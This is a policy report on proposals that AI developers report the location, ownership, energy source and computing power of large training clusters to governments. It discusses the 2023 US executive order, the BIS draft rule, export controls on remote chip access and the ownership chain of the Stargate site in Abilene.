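# What governments may need to know about large AI training data centres: location, ownership, energy source and power

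## Large training clusters and the proposal to report them

Artificial intelligence companies train their largest models in data centres that hold tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The biggest site now in operation can draw close to a gigawatt of electricity, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Since 2023, officials and researchers have proposed that companies report these sites to a government. In a short University of Cambridge paper, *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, Haydn Belfield (2025) suggested that developers share the location, ownership, primary energy source and total computing power of the computing cluster before they begin a major training run. An American executive order of 2023 had already included location and computing power.

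### Chips, clusters and training

An AI chip is a processor that performs a very large number of multiplications and additions at the same time. Most AI chips were developed from graphics processors, which use the same sort of arithmetic to draw images on a screen, and engineers still call them GPUs. A data centre is a building that houses these chips, supplies their electricity, removes their heat and connects them to one another and to outside networks.

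A training cluster is a set of chips with connections fast enough to train an AI model together. A modern model consists of billions or trillions of numbers, called weights or parameters. To train it, the chips run a batch of examples through the model, measure how far its output is from the right answer, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this for weeks or months, over trillions of words. The job is far too big for one chip, so developers split it across many, which must exchange partial results at nearly every step. If the connections are slow, expensive hardware sits idle. A cluster may fill one hall of a data centre, a whole campus or, with more difficulty, several campuses.

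Inference is the use of a finished model to produce answers. Each request needs only a small group of chips and doesn't depend on other requests, so a company can spread inference over many sites. Training and inference often use identical hardware, though, and an operator can switch a cluster between them. Training also now includes a good deal of inference. In reinforcement learning, for example, the model generates many answers to a problem and a scoring procedure rewards the good ones. Anyone drafting a requirement to report training must therefore decide which of these activities count.

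### Operations and watts

Computing and electricity each have a rate and a total, and these four quantities are easy to confuse. A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one addition or multiplication of two numbers that may have fractional parts. Computing power is the rate, measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Nvidia's H100 chip, introduced in 2022 and since overtaken by faster models, performs about 10^15 FLOP/s at the 16-bit precision common in training. If it works at its full rated speed for an hour, it completes a total of about 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP. The total for an entire training run is the model's training compute.

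The chip draws up to 700 watts of electrical power, which is the rate at which it uses electricity. At 700 watts, it uses 0.7 kilowatt-hours of energy in an hour. Converting figures for computation into figures for electricity requires knowing which chip was used, because newer designs perform more operations per watt.

The power of a whole site is usually given in megawatts (MW, millions of watts) or gigawatts (billions). In *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing behind AI, ranked Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre in operation in September 2026, at about 946 MW. Elon Musk's company xAI built the site in Memphis, Tennessee. Running at that level for a full year, it would use about 8.3 million megawatt-hours. An American home draws a little over one kilowatt on average, so 946 MW could supply a city of roughly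 800,000 homes.

In January 2025, SecurityWeek quoted Tarun Chhabra, then a technology adviser in the Biden White House, as forecasting that leading developers would want training data centres of up to five gigawatts by around 2028. Colossus 2 has about a fifth of that capacity.

### Executive Order 14110

The US attempt to make companies report their clusters began on 30 October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on the safe development and use of AI. The order (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to impose two reporting duties under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence.

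The first duty applied to developers of what the order called dual-use foundation models, meaning large general-purpose models that could pose serious risks to security or public health. They had to report their current and planned training activities, the ownership and protection of the model's weights, and the results of safety tests. The second duty required any company, individual or organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster" to report its existence, location and total computing power.

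Until Commerce could write its own definitions, the order supplied some. A model counted if its training used more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. A cluster counted if it met three conditions:

- its machines stood together in a single data centre;
- network links of over 100 gigabits per second connected them "transitively", so that two machines counted as connected when both had a link to a third;
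- its theoretical maximum for AI training was 10^20 operations per second.

At the H100's rated speed, meeting that last condition takes about 100,000 chips. The networking condition distinguishes a training cluster from a warehouse of unconnected servers, which might have the same theoretical computing capacity but be of little use for training one model.

A cluster at the hardware threshold of 10^20 operations per second, running at its theoretical maximum, would take a million seconds, or eleven and a half days, to perform the 10^26 operations that define the model threshold. Real training runs reach only part of that maximum, and at 40 per cent the same job takes about a month. Such a cluster could therefore train a model that reaches the model threshold in an ordinary training run, and a government that knew of the cluster would have some warning of the model.

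Under a neighbouring clause, the Commerce Department had to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who rented their computers to train large models that could be used for malicious cyber activity.

### The proposed rule of September 2024

Commerce first collected the information by survey. On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, sent mandatory questions to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. BIS published its proposal for a permanent system in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September 2024.

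BIS kept the thresholds of 10^26 operations for a training run and 10^20 operations per second for a cluster, although a cluster now had to exceed its threshold. *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024), a briefing by the law firm Akin Gump, gives the cluster threshold as 100 exaflops. BIS also raised the networking condition from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, as another law firm, Mayer Brown (2024), pointed out, and left out the order's reference to a single data centre. The faster networking requirement excludes some clusters that the order would have covered, but the omission might bring in a cluster spread over several buildings. It is unclear how far apart those buildings could be, because the text still referred to "data center networking".

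BIS also specified that one multiplication followed by one addition counts as two operations. Companies had to state the maximum "without sparsity". This excludes the effect of a hardware feature that skips zeros in the calculation and lets manufacturers advertise a higher speed. BIS defined training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, and expressly included fine-tuning with human feedback. The definition is broad enough to cover reinforcement learning.

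Each quarter, in April, July, October and January, companies above a threshold would email BIS a notice of relevant activities under way or planned for the next six months. BIS would reply with detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. A company with nothing to report in a later quarter would still have to confirm that, and could stop only after seven confirmations in a row.

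This schedule gives a government three to six months' notice of a project planned well ahead. A training run due to start on 14 October would appear in the April notice, which covers the period up to 15 October, while a run due to start on 16 October would first appear in July. A company that decided on a run and began it between two filing dates could report it after the start without breaking the schedule.

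The duty applied to American citizens and permanent residents, to organisations formed under American law, including their foreign branches, and to anyone located in the United States. BIS estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and possibly none. It put their combined burden at 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours each if there were 15. Failure to report could bring a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison, according to Mayer Brown. The answers would be confidential under the Defense Production Act, which bars their publication unless the president finds that withholding them is contrary to the national defence.

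The draft's introduction repeats that companies must report the location and computing power of their clusters, but neither is on the list of topics that BIS would have to ask about. Those topics all concern models: training activities, weights, safety tests and other matters of safety or national security. An owner would have had to give notice that a qualifying cluster existed. BIS could also have asked for its location, since the list was open-ended, but the binding text did not guarantee that anyone would record it.

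The reasons BIS gave partly explain this. BIS wanted to know how many American companies had the hardware to build advanced models, whether the defence industry could rely on those models, and what hostile states or groups might do with them. Its reasons did not concern electricity or emissions, and it did not ask for a cluster's energy source.

### What became of the order and the rule

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He did so through Executive Order 14148 (Federal Register, 2025), which lists it among many revoked orders without a specific reason. He confirmed the revocation to the Speaker of the House in a letter of 17 March, which appears in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025).

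The revocation of Executive Order 14110 did not automatically end the proposed rule. Trump's order instructed the directors of two White House councils, on domestic and economic policy, to review what agencies had done under the revoked orders and to rescind, replace or amend it "as appropriate". The rule had cited three sources of authority: the Defense Production Act, a 2012 order that delegates powers under the Act, and Executive Order 14110. The revocation removed only the third. Commerce therefore lost the president's instruction to collect the information but kept the legal means to do so, though Congress has to renew the Act periodically.

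Eight months later, the rule was still listed as planned. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025), published on 8 September, reproduces the department's spring 2025 agenda, which lists the reporting rule under "Final Rule Stage". The same list has an entry for rescinding another Biden-era measure, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which restricted exports of AI chips, but none for withdrawing the reporting rule. This is modest evidence that the department intended to issue the rule, since agencies often carry old entries from one agenda to the next. No record of a later final rule or formal withdrawal has been found, and the proposal's status in October 2026 is uncertain.

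### The Seoul commitments

Belfield's proposal instead builds on voluntary promises that companies made. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies from several countries signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and Belfield draws on two of these commitments. In Commitment I, the companies undertake to assess the risks of their most advanced models throughout a model's life, including, "as appropriate, before and during training". In Commitment VII, they undertake to tell the public how they are carrying out the other commitments, except where publication would increase risk or would reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit for society. They should still share the withheld information with "trusted actors", including their home governments, "as appropriate".

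A home government here is the government of the country where the developer is based. The cluster may stand somewhere else.

Neither commitment says which facts a company should share before training. Belfield supplies a list of eight:

- when the company expects training to begin and end;
- how much training compute it expects to use, in FLOP;
- what the training data contain, for example biological sequences, and what protects them against deliberate corruption;
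- how capable the company expects the model to be, and whether it may approach a risk threshold;
- how the company will monitor the model's progress and risks during training;
- where the cluster or clusters are, who owns them, their primary energy source and the total computing power of each;
- what physical, personnel and cybersecurity measures are in place;
- which teams, inside and outside the company, will test the model, and with what time and resources.

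A single entry covers the cluster's location, ownership, energy source and power. Belfield says this information could reassure governments that no frontier training run is taking place without their knowledge, and help them assess security threats, identify which company is accountable and estimate emissions.

Much of the list's value comes from comparing its entries. Belfield points out that training time, compute, data and expected capability should be in some proportion to one another, and that a mismatch would justify further questions. The cluster's computing power also limits how many operations it can perform in a given time. A cluster of 10^20 operations per second cannot perform more than about 7.8 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, so a company that declared a larger total for such a run would have made a mistake or left out some of its hardware.

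Belfield also responds to the complaint that reporting would be a burden. He argues that companies plan these runs long in advance and already have all the information on the list, so reporting it would cost a small fraction of what the run costs. The BIS estimate of about 330 hours a year, or about two months of one employee's time, supports his argument.

### How the proposal differs from the order

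Belfield adds ownership and primary energy source to the details the order required. The order used the word "ownership" for a model's weights, but hardly needed it for clusters. Whoever acquired, developed or possessed the hardware had to report it, so the owner would usually have identified itself by filing. Belfield would ask the company that trains the model, which may rent its cluster from another company, so the report needs to name the owner separately.

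The order and Belfield's proposal also differ in which clusters they cover. The order covered any cluster above the threshold, whatever its owner did with it. Belfield's proposal covers only clusters that a developer will use for a frontier training run, and it sets no numerical threshold. He asks for more information about fewer sites, and his proposal would miss a large cluster whose owner had no declared plan to train anything.

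### What the public would learn, and what only governments

Belfield uses the test in Commitment VII to decide who should receive each item. By default, the company publishes the information. If full publication would increase risk, it publishes a limited version and gives the rest to trusted actors such as its home government. Security measures are his clearest example. The company could tell the public whether it considers its protection adequate, and tell the government which of the five security levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation, it has reached. If the information is commercially sensitive, the company weighs that sensitivity against the public benefit.

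Applying the first part of the test to the cluster, Belfield concedes that naming the site of a training run might invite a cyberattack. But he expects the largest clusters to become obvious anyway, because he thinks a one-gigawatt cluster is too big to be economical for inference, and he notes that satellite images can show gas turbines or a connection to a nearby power plant. Where a risk remains, he says, the full details should go only to trusted actors. Belfield offers no calculation to support his claim about inference. An operator can also use the same chips for either training or inference, so a site's size is weak evidence of what it is being used for in a given month.

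He does not decide whether the commercial risks outweigh the public benefits. Companies may fear that the four facts will reveal their costs to competitors, while the public would gain better forecasts of capability and emissions, and he writes that "these costs and benefits must be weighed against one another". He repeats that sentence, or a close variant, for most of the other items. His test is therefore only a procedure for deciding what to disclose, and under a voluntary commitment the company that holds the information carries it out. The BIS proposal had avoided this problem by keeping everything confidential.

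### Two meanings of power

Belfield's phrase "total computing power" follows the wording of the executive order, which measured clusters in operations per second. Neither the order nor Belfield's list includes a site's electrical demand in megawatts, which is what an electricity grid operator would mean by "total power". Belfield does use the electrical measure when he describes a cluster as one gigawatt in size.

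The omission affects his own aims, because a government needs to know how much electricity a training run used, as well as its source, to estimate the run's emissions. It would have to infer the amount from the computing power, the type of chip and the length of the run. The discussion below therefore covers both computing power and electrical power.

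## Location: where a training run takes place and which government can act on it

The 2023 executive order and Belfield's proposal both call for the location of a cluster, but neither specifies how exact it must be, so a company could name a country or give the coordinates of a building. Governments need different levels of detail for different tasks. Some cases also have no single answer, because a developer may train one model on several campuses, or a company may run a site in a country whose government has little power over it.

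### Country, county and coordinates

Knowing the country is enough to establish which government has authority over the site, and often whether AI chips shipped there need an export licence. In a federation such as the United States, officials also need to know the state, because states have their own laws on AI, construction and pollution.

A county or grid zone (a part of the electricity network that the operator plans and balances as a unit) is more precise. Colossus 2, for instance, is in Shelby County, Tennessee. This level of detail is suitable for planning a district's electricity, water and emergency services. It conceals the exact site if the county has many data centres, but not if it is a rural county with only one.

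Latitude and longitude to two decimal places locate a site to within about a kilometre, and four decimal places to within about ten metres. Inspectors, police and air-defence units need this much detail, as do officials comparing a company's declaration with a satellite image. Coordinates also prevent double counting. An owner and a tenant may report the same campus under different names, and an official who knew only the county could mistake it for two sites.

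### Could a register exclude an undisclosed run?

Belfield hopes that reporting will reassure governments that no frontier training run is taking place without their knowledge. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, gives the same reason for requiring companies to report large data centres. The argument has three premises:

- A frontier training run needs more chips than any but the largest sites can hold.
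- The government has a complete list of those sites.
- The government can find out whether anyone is training a model at a given site on the list.

The evidence for the first premise is the growth of training compute. Belfield estimated in 2024 that, if the trend continued, a training run in 2030 could use 2 × 10^29 FLOP. It would need tens of millions of chips as fast as Nvidia's H100 and five gigawatts of power. Few companies could afford this, so regulators could concentrate on the five or ten largest. He also said that much more efficient algorithms, or advances in training a model across scattered sites, would weaken his case.

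Any register needs a size threshold, but a developer can carry out a large training run on a cluster below it. A cluster of 50,000 H100s, about half the executive order's threshold for clusters, would not have had to be reported. Yet at 40 per cent of its rated speed it could perform 10^26 operations, the order's threshold for a model, in 58 days, and a cluster of 25,000 could do so in under four months. The developer would still have had to report the training run itself, so the government would have learned of it from an honest company, but the register would not have helped against a company that hid its run. A lower threshold would close some of this gap but would also add many more ordinary data centres to the register.

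Sites above the threshold pose a different problem, because operators can use them for both training and inference. Suppose a company has 500,000 H100s on one campus and uses them mainly to answer customers' requests. It could use a fifth of them for a month to complete a training run of 10^26 operations while the rest kept answering requests. A government that knew only the address, the owner and the number of chips could not tell that the run had taken place.

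For this reason Belfield treats the reporting of sites as a first step. He suggests that auditors of the largest data centres could later receive detailed but anonymised reports on how operators use their chips. In one technique he describes, which the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023, an auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't respond in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns nothing about the content of the work, which protects the company's secrets. But a chip busy with inference might respond late too, so the auditor would also need a trustworthy account of the site's declared work.

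A register of data centres can't by itself rule out an undisclosed training run. It gives auditors a list of sites to check, but their assurance covers only those sites. If they account for every chip at 40 registered sites, they could still miss a run at a forty-first that its owner never declared. Finding an undeclared site takes other methods, such as satellite images and electricity records.

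### One run on several campuses

Companies can also stay below a threshold for single sites by dividing a training run among several. Distance makes this harder. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a message and its reply between campuses 1,000 kilometres apart take at least ten milliseconds, and chips that exchange results at nearly every step would spend much of their time waiting. Cruzes (2026), in *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*, qualitatively rates training as less portable than inference or the analysis of stored data, because thousands of chips must stay synchronised. He works for Ciena, which makes optical networking equipment, but wrote in a personal capacity.

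Developers can nevertheless design a run for several sites. Google trained Gemini Ultra, the largest of its first Gemini models, on chips in multiple data centres, according to its 2023 technical report. Each large group of chips held a full copy of the model, divided among chips that had to communicate constantly. The groups worked on different training examples, so they had to exchange only the resulting adjustments to the weights.

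A few weeks before that report appeared, researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo, in which each group of chips trains by itself for hundreds of steps before sharing its adjustments. In a test with eight groups, this worked as well as constant synchronisation and needed about 500 times less communication. The models in that test were tiny compared with frontier models, so the result is only weak evidence that a developer could train a frontier model this way.

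The location of a run of this kind has to be given as a list of sites. A developer with four campuses of 40,000 H100s each would have 1.6 times the computing power of the order's threshold, but the order counted only machines in a single data centre, so none of the four campuses would have qualified.

An American export rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 instead adds up computing power across "linked data centers". According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), these are facilities that operators network to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data "as a unified whole". This definition would be too broad for a register of training clusters, because cloud companies routinely balance work and copy data between sites that never train a model together. The law firm advises operators with several sites to check whether the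 rule might combine them all.

A better test for training would be whether the sites exchange adjustments to the weights of the same model. The developer could then report the coordinates of each site, the number and type of chips there, and the dates on which it takes part. If the sites are in different countries, a government that hosts a quarter of the chips can stop that quarter, but the developer may be able to continue more slowly elsewhere. That government also can't work out the size of the whole run from what it sees on its own territory, so it would have to learn that from the developer or the other governments.

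### Protecting the sites

A second reason to report location is defence. A cluster that trains a frontier model is a valuable target for spies and saboteurs, and in wartime for missiles and drones. Governments have intelligence services, police and air defences that companies lack, and can use them better if they know which sites matter most.

Physical attack became a practical concern in the Gulf in 2026. The United States and Israel launched air strikes on Iran on 28 February. The next day, objects struck a data centre in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) owned by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division, and started a fire. AWS soon confirmed that drones had directly hit two of its facilities in the UAE and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain. In a statement quoted in The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting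 services* (2026), AWS described structural damage, loss of power and water damage from firefighting. AWS did not name an attacker, but Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) attributes the attack to Iran.

AWS divides its cloud regions into "availability zones", groups of data centres separate enough that customers can keep working if one zone fails. The drones hit two of the three zones in the UAE (Goel, *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes*, 2026). AWS at first expected to need at least a day to restore power and connections. Six months later it announced that it could not restart several of the sites (Geo News, *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres*, 2026). Some customers lost data permanently (Markovic, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, 2026).

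These were general cloud facilities that served banks, businesses and government bodies, and nobody has identified a training cluster among them. Cloud customers with backups elsewhere can move to another region, as AWS advised its customers to do. A training cluster might be harder to replace, because the developer would need another of similar size and a recent copy of the partly trained model stored somewhere safe.

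The attacks are strong evidence of the danger, but weaker evidence that reporting would reduce it. A large data centre needs building permits and a grid connection, so the host country's authorities almost certainly know it exists. But they may not know which building contains a frontier training run, and that could affect where they place their defences. For this purpose, reporting a site's coordinates is useful only if the report also describes what the site does.

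Under Belfield's proposal, the information may also go to the wrong government. The UAE's armed forces defend sites in the UAE, so a report that an American developer files with the US government helps them only if that government passes it on. A host government can also act without a report from a developer. The UAE, for example, is considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

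Location is less useful against espionage. An intruder who breaks in through the network doesn't need the address, and to stop one, a national cybersecurity agency needs a contact at the company, a description of its systems and the dates of the run. In September 2024 Belfield wrote that no company met the third of RAND's five security levels, which is meant to stop criminal syndicates and disloyal employees. Telling governments where the data centres were would not have improved that security. Location does help against spies who work at or near the site, for instance by letting officials investigate who is buying the land next door.

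### Territory, nationality and control

A third reason to report location is that a government needs it to determine whether its law applies to a site. Under the territorial principle of international law, a state has jurisdiction over what happens on its soil. Under the nationality principle, it also has jurisdiction over its citizens and companies when they act abroad. A cluster's address therefore identifies one government with jurisdiction, but others may have it too.

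Suppose a French developer trains a model in Norway on a cluster that an American company operates. Norway has a claim to jurisdiction because the cluster is on its territory, the United States because the operator is American, and France because the developer is French. Under Belfield's proposal, the report would go to the French government, which could question the developer but could not send an inspector into the building without Norway's consent. If the cluster's owner is from a fourth country, that country's government may also have a claim.

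In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often foreign companies operate data centres. They collected public information on 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries outside the United States, worth a combined $360 billion, and recorded the nationality of each operator. American companies operated only 18 per cent of the projects, but these made up 48 per cent of the total value. Among projects with reported AI uses, the American share of value was 56 per cent. Across the full sample, companies from the host country operated 11 per cent of the value, and the researchers could not identify an operator for 36 per cent.

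That last figure makes the shares very uncertain. If domestic companies operated every unidentified project, their share would rise to 47 per cent, about the same as the American share. If American companies operated them all, the American share would be 84 per cent. The study is also limited because the researchers stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024 and used investment to estimate computing power, although building costs differ between countries. They also began by searching for "sovereign compute projects", which probably favoured schemes that governments had publicised. The finding that many governments host expensive data centres run by foreign companies still seems sound.

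Richardson and colleagues also estimate how far American jurisdiction might reach. They start with an estimate by the market research firm Synergy Research Group that 54 per cent of the world's computing capacity is in the United States, then add 48 per cent of the remaining 46 per cent to reach about 76 per cent. This figure, which they call rough, measures potential legal claims. They write that whether a claim becomes control depends on a state's power to enforce it, the company's cooperation and agreements with other governments.

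The host government and the operator's government each have powers the other lacks. The host can send police, withdraw a permit or have the electricity cut off. The operator's government can order the company to keep records, hand over data or refuse a customer, and both the United States and China have laws that oblige their companies to provide data stored abroad. Cruzes distinguishes legal sovereignty, meaning jurisdiction and formal ownership, from operational sovereignty, the ability to observe a system, make decisions about it and carry them out. A host that can shut down a cluster but can't find out what it is computing has considerable legal sovereignty but little operational sovereignty. It already knows where the site is, but to gain more operational sovereignty it would need information from the operator about how the site is used.

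### Location in export controls

American export controls on AI chips already require companies to account for where chips go. Since October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted sales of advanced chips to China, at first based mainly on the shipment's destination. In October 2023 it extended the controls to chips bound for other countries if they were for a company headquartered in China or Macau.

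Chinese companies could still rent access to advanced American chips abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of these chips, partly because data centres there sold computing time to customers in China. The chips were at the locations listed in their export papers, so a government that checked only location would have found nothing wrong.

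The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has tried several ways of controlling who uses chips remotely. Its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) created a scheme to approve trusted data centres in advance, so that they could receive chips without a licence for every shipment. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made screening remote users a condition of licences to sell certain chips to China and Macau.

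The much broader rule of November 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the site will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. It also covers customers whose ultimate parent is such a company. The rule is meant to stop companies from evading existing limits through "data centers in third countries", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

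The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. This equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40 per cent of their rated speed, 750 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. The limit is therefore far too low to single out frontier training runs, and BIS will have to look at many smaller customers.

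A data centre abroad also needs a licence for chips it has already installed if it later starts to sell more than the permitted amount to a restricted customer, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule covers customers from unrestricted countries that train models for restricted ones. If a data centre refuses to provide information about its customers, the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

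Destination still matters where BIS sees a high risk of smuggling. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the UAE, with an exception for preapproved entities. Companies with American headquarters need no licence for the first five countries if the exporter sends BIS a monthly report naming the parties and their ultimate parents, the final destination, the chip model, the quantity and the total processing performance. These reports will give BIS much of what Belfield wants to know about location, ownership and computing power, but they cover shipments rather than training runs, apply only to these countries and omit the energy source. Malaysia's trade minister has announced that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use, so the host government may soon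 hold similar information.

The rule's legal basis is open to dispute. BIS used to advise that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the customer receives no hardware, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, which suggests that it once doubted it had that authority. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule covered such services all along. It is accepting comments on the new rule until 19 January 2027.

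### Tracking the chips themselves

Export papers show where a company said it would send its chips, but members of Congress want a way to check where the chips are now. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, would have required every advanced chip to have a mechanism for "location verification" before export, starting within 180 days of enactment, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*.

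One proposed way to check a chip's location relies on the speed of light. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. If the reply arrives within one millisecond, the chip can't be more than about 100 kilometres away. A slow connection can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never closer, so several servers can confirm that a chip is in Malaysia, for example, and not in China. The method is precise enough to identify the country but not the building.

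The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to none in March 2026, but accounts of what that version requires conflict. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reported that it did not require companies to build in location tracking and would accept some of their existing security practices. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* summarises a release from the House committee on China that lists location verification among the bill's requirements.

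Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports, citing unnamed sources, that by early December congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence act. The version she describes would make the Commerce Department require either location tracking or "inventory monitoring" for chips sent abroad. A company might meet the second requirement by counting its chips and keeping records, without any signal from the hardware. A companion bill, the AI Overwatch Act, contains further limits on remote access by Chinese companies. Neither bill had become law, but Congress has passed a defence act every year for half a century.

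On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require its "neocloud" customers outside the United States to install software that can track the location of their processors for American government audits. Neoclouds are companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. Nvidia belongs to an industry group that had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Both the software and the Chip Security Act apply to chips abroad, so the American government would learn nothing from them about clusters in the United States. Synergy estimates that the country has more than half of the world's computing capacity.

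## Ownership: who is responsible for a training cluster

In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) report that companies' share of the computing power in the large AI systems they could find rose from less than 40 per cent in 2019 to about 80 per cent in 2025. The share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60 per cent to about 15 per cent. The small remainder in 2025 belonged to mixed projects, such as private systems for which a government had paid more than a quarter of the cost. The shift matters because governments had little need for a reporting rule when they had bought the systems themselves.

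The dataset covers about 500 systems from 2019 to 2025 and draws on company announcements, supercomputer rankings and web searches. It includes only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, with about half of Meta's capacity and none of Apple's. These gaps probably don't threaten the main finding, because governments publish more about their computers than companies do, so most of the missing systems are likely to be private.

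The same dataset puts about 75 per cent of computing power in the United States and about 15 per cent in China as of March 2025. With such low coverage, one large unreported cluster could shift these shares noticeably. China's share seems to have risen to about 40 per cent in early 2022 and then fallen, but the researchers aren't sure whether these changes were real or resulted from gaps in their data. They checked the country shares against other evidence and consider them broadly reliable.

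These country shares are based on where the machines are, but the owner may be based in another country, and customers around the world can rent many of the systems. A government that wants to know who is responsible for a cluster therefore has to decide what it means by "owner".

### The companies behind one site

Some developers own almost everything they use. Google, for instance, trains its models mainly on chips of its own design in its own data centres. *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023) estimated that the user of the hardware owned and ran the building in roughly 60 per cent of data centres. The rest were colocation sites, where a specialist company supplies the building, electricity and cooling for other companies' hardware. The hardware's owner may rent it out as a cloud service, so a developer can be several contracts away from the company that owns the building.

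OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, was the first site of Stargate, a programme of very large data centres that OpenAI runs with several partners. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September 2026, on more than 100,000 chips there, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

Lancium, an energy infrastructure company, owns the land and leases part of its campus to the data centre builder Crusoe (Development Corporation of Abilene, 2025). Lancium also built the campus's first electrical substation. According to Robb (2025), in *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory*, Lancium provides only the land and the power supply.

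When Crusoe (2024) announced the project, it planned to own the data centre itself. By the following May, Crusoe (2025) described a $15 billion joint venture with funds managed by Blue Owl, an investment company, and Primary Digital Infrastructure, which advises on and invests in data centres. A news summary, TBPN Digest's *Crusoe Energy secures $15B financing for 1.2 GW Abilene data center campus* (2025), reports that a separate property company holds the buildings and that JPMorgan leads a group of banks lending just over $7 billion for the expansion. The summary is weaker evidence than a filing, but the arrangement it describes is common.

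A company of this kind, often called a special-purpose company, exists to hold one asset and the debts attached to it. If the project fails, the lenders can usually claim the buildings and the rent but not the investors' other property, so they care a lot about who the tenant is. At Abilene the tenant is Oracle, a software and cloud computing company, which agreed to lease the site for 15 years, according to the technology commentator Siegler. Crusoe's announcement of the joint venture did not name the tenant.

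Oracle leases land, buildings and power but buys most of the equipment inside, as its executives explained in AllMind AI's *ORCL Q2 2026 Earnings Call*. It starts paying for a lease only when it receives the finished data centre. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* lists Oracle as the owner of the chips and OpenAI as their user. OpenAI pays Oracle as a cloud customer. Cheddar's *OpenAI shows off Stargate AI data center in Texas* describes their deal, under which OpenAI is to buy $300 billion of computing capacity.

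Chip ownership varies between contracts, even within one cloud company. Oracle (2026) told investors in June that some large AI customers had paid in advance for their chips and that others had bought chips and supplied them to Oracle. Together these arrangements were worth $75 billion across the company. Oracle has also said that suppliers might lease chips to it. The chips in an Oracle data centre could therefore belong to the developer or to a supplier.

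The table lists the parties at Abilene, with the questions that each could probably answer and those that it probably could not.

| Party | At Abilene | What a government could ask it | What it probably could not answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landowner | Lancium | Which companies lease parts of the campus, and how much electrical capacity each has | What the tenants' computers are doing |
| Owner of the buildings | The joint venture's property company | Who rents the buildings and until when, and how much power and cooling they can supply | Whether a training run is under way |
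| Tenant and chip owner | Oracle | How many chips there are, of what type, and which customers have them | What data a model learns from, or how capable it is |
| Operator | Oracle, for the computers | When the machines run or fail, and who has access to them | Why the customer is running a particular job |
| Cloud customer and developer | OpenAI | The dates, size and purpose of a training run, and how the company tests and protects the model | Who has invested in the buildings |
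| Lenders and investors | JPMorgan, Blue Owl's funds and others | Who guarantees the debts, and who takes control after a default | Anything about a training run |

### A form with one box for the owner

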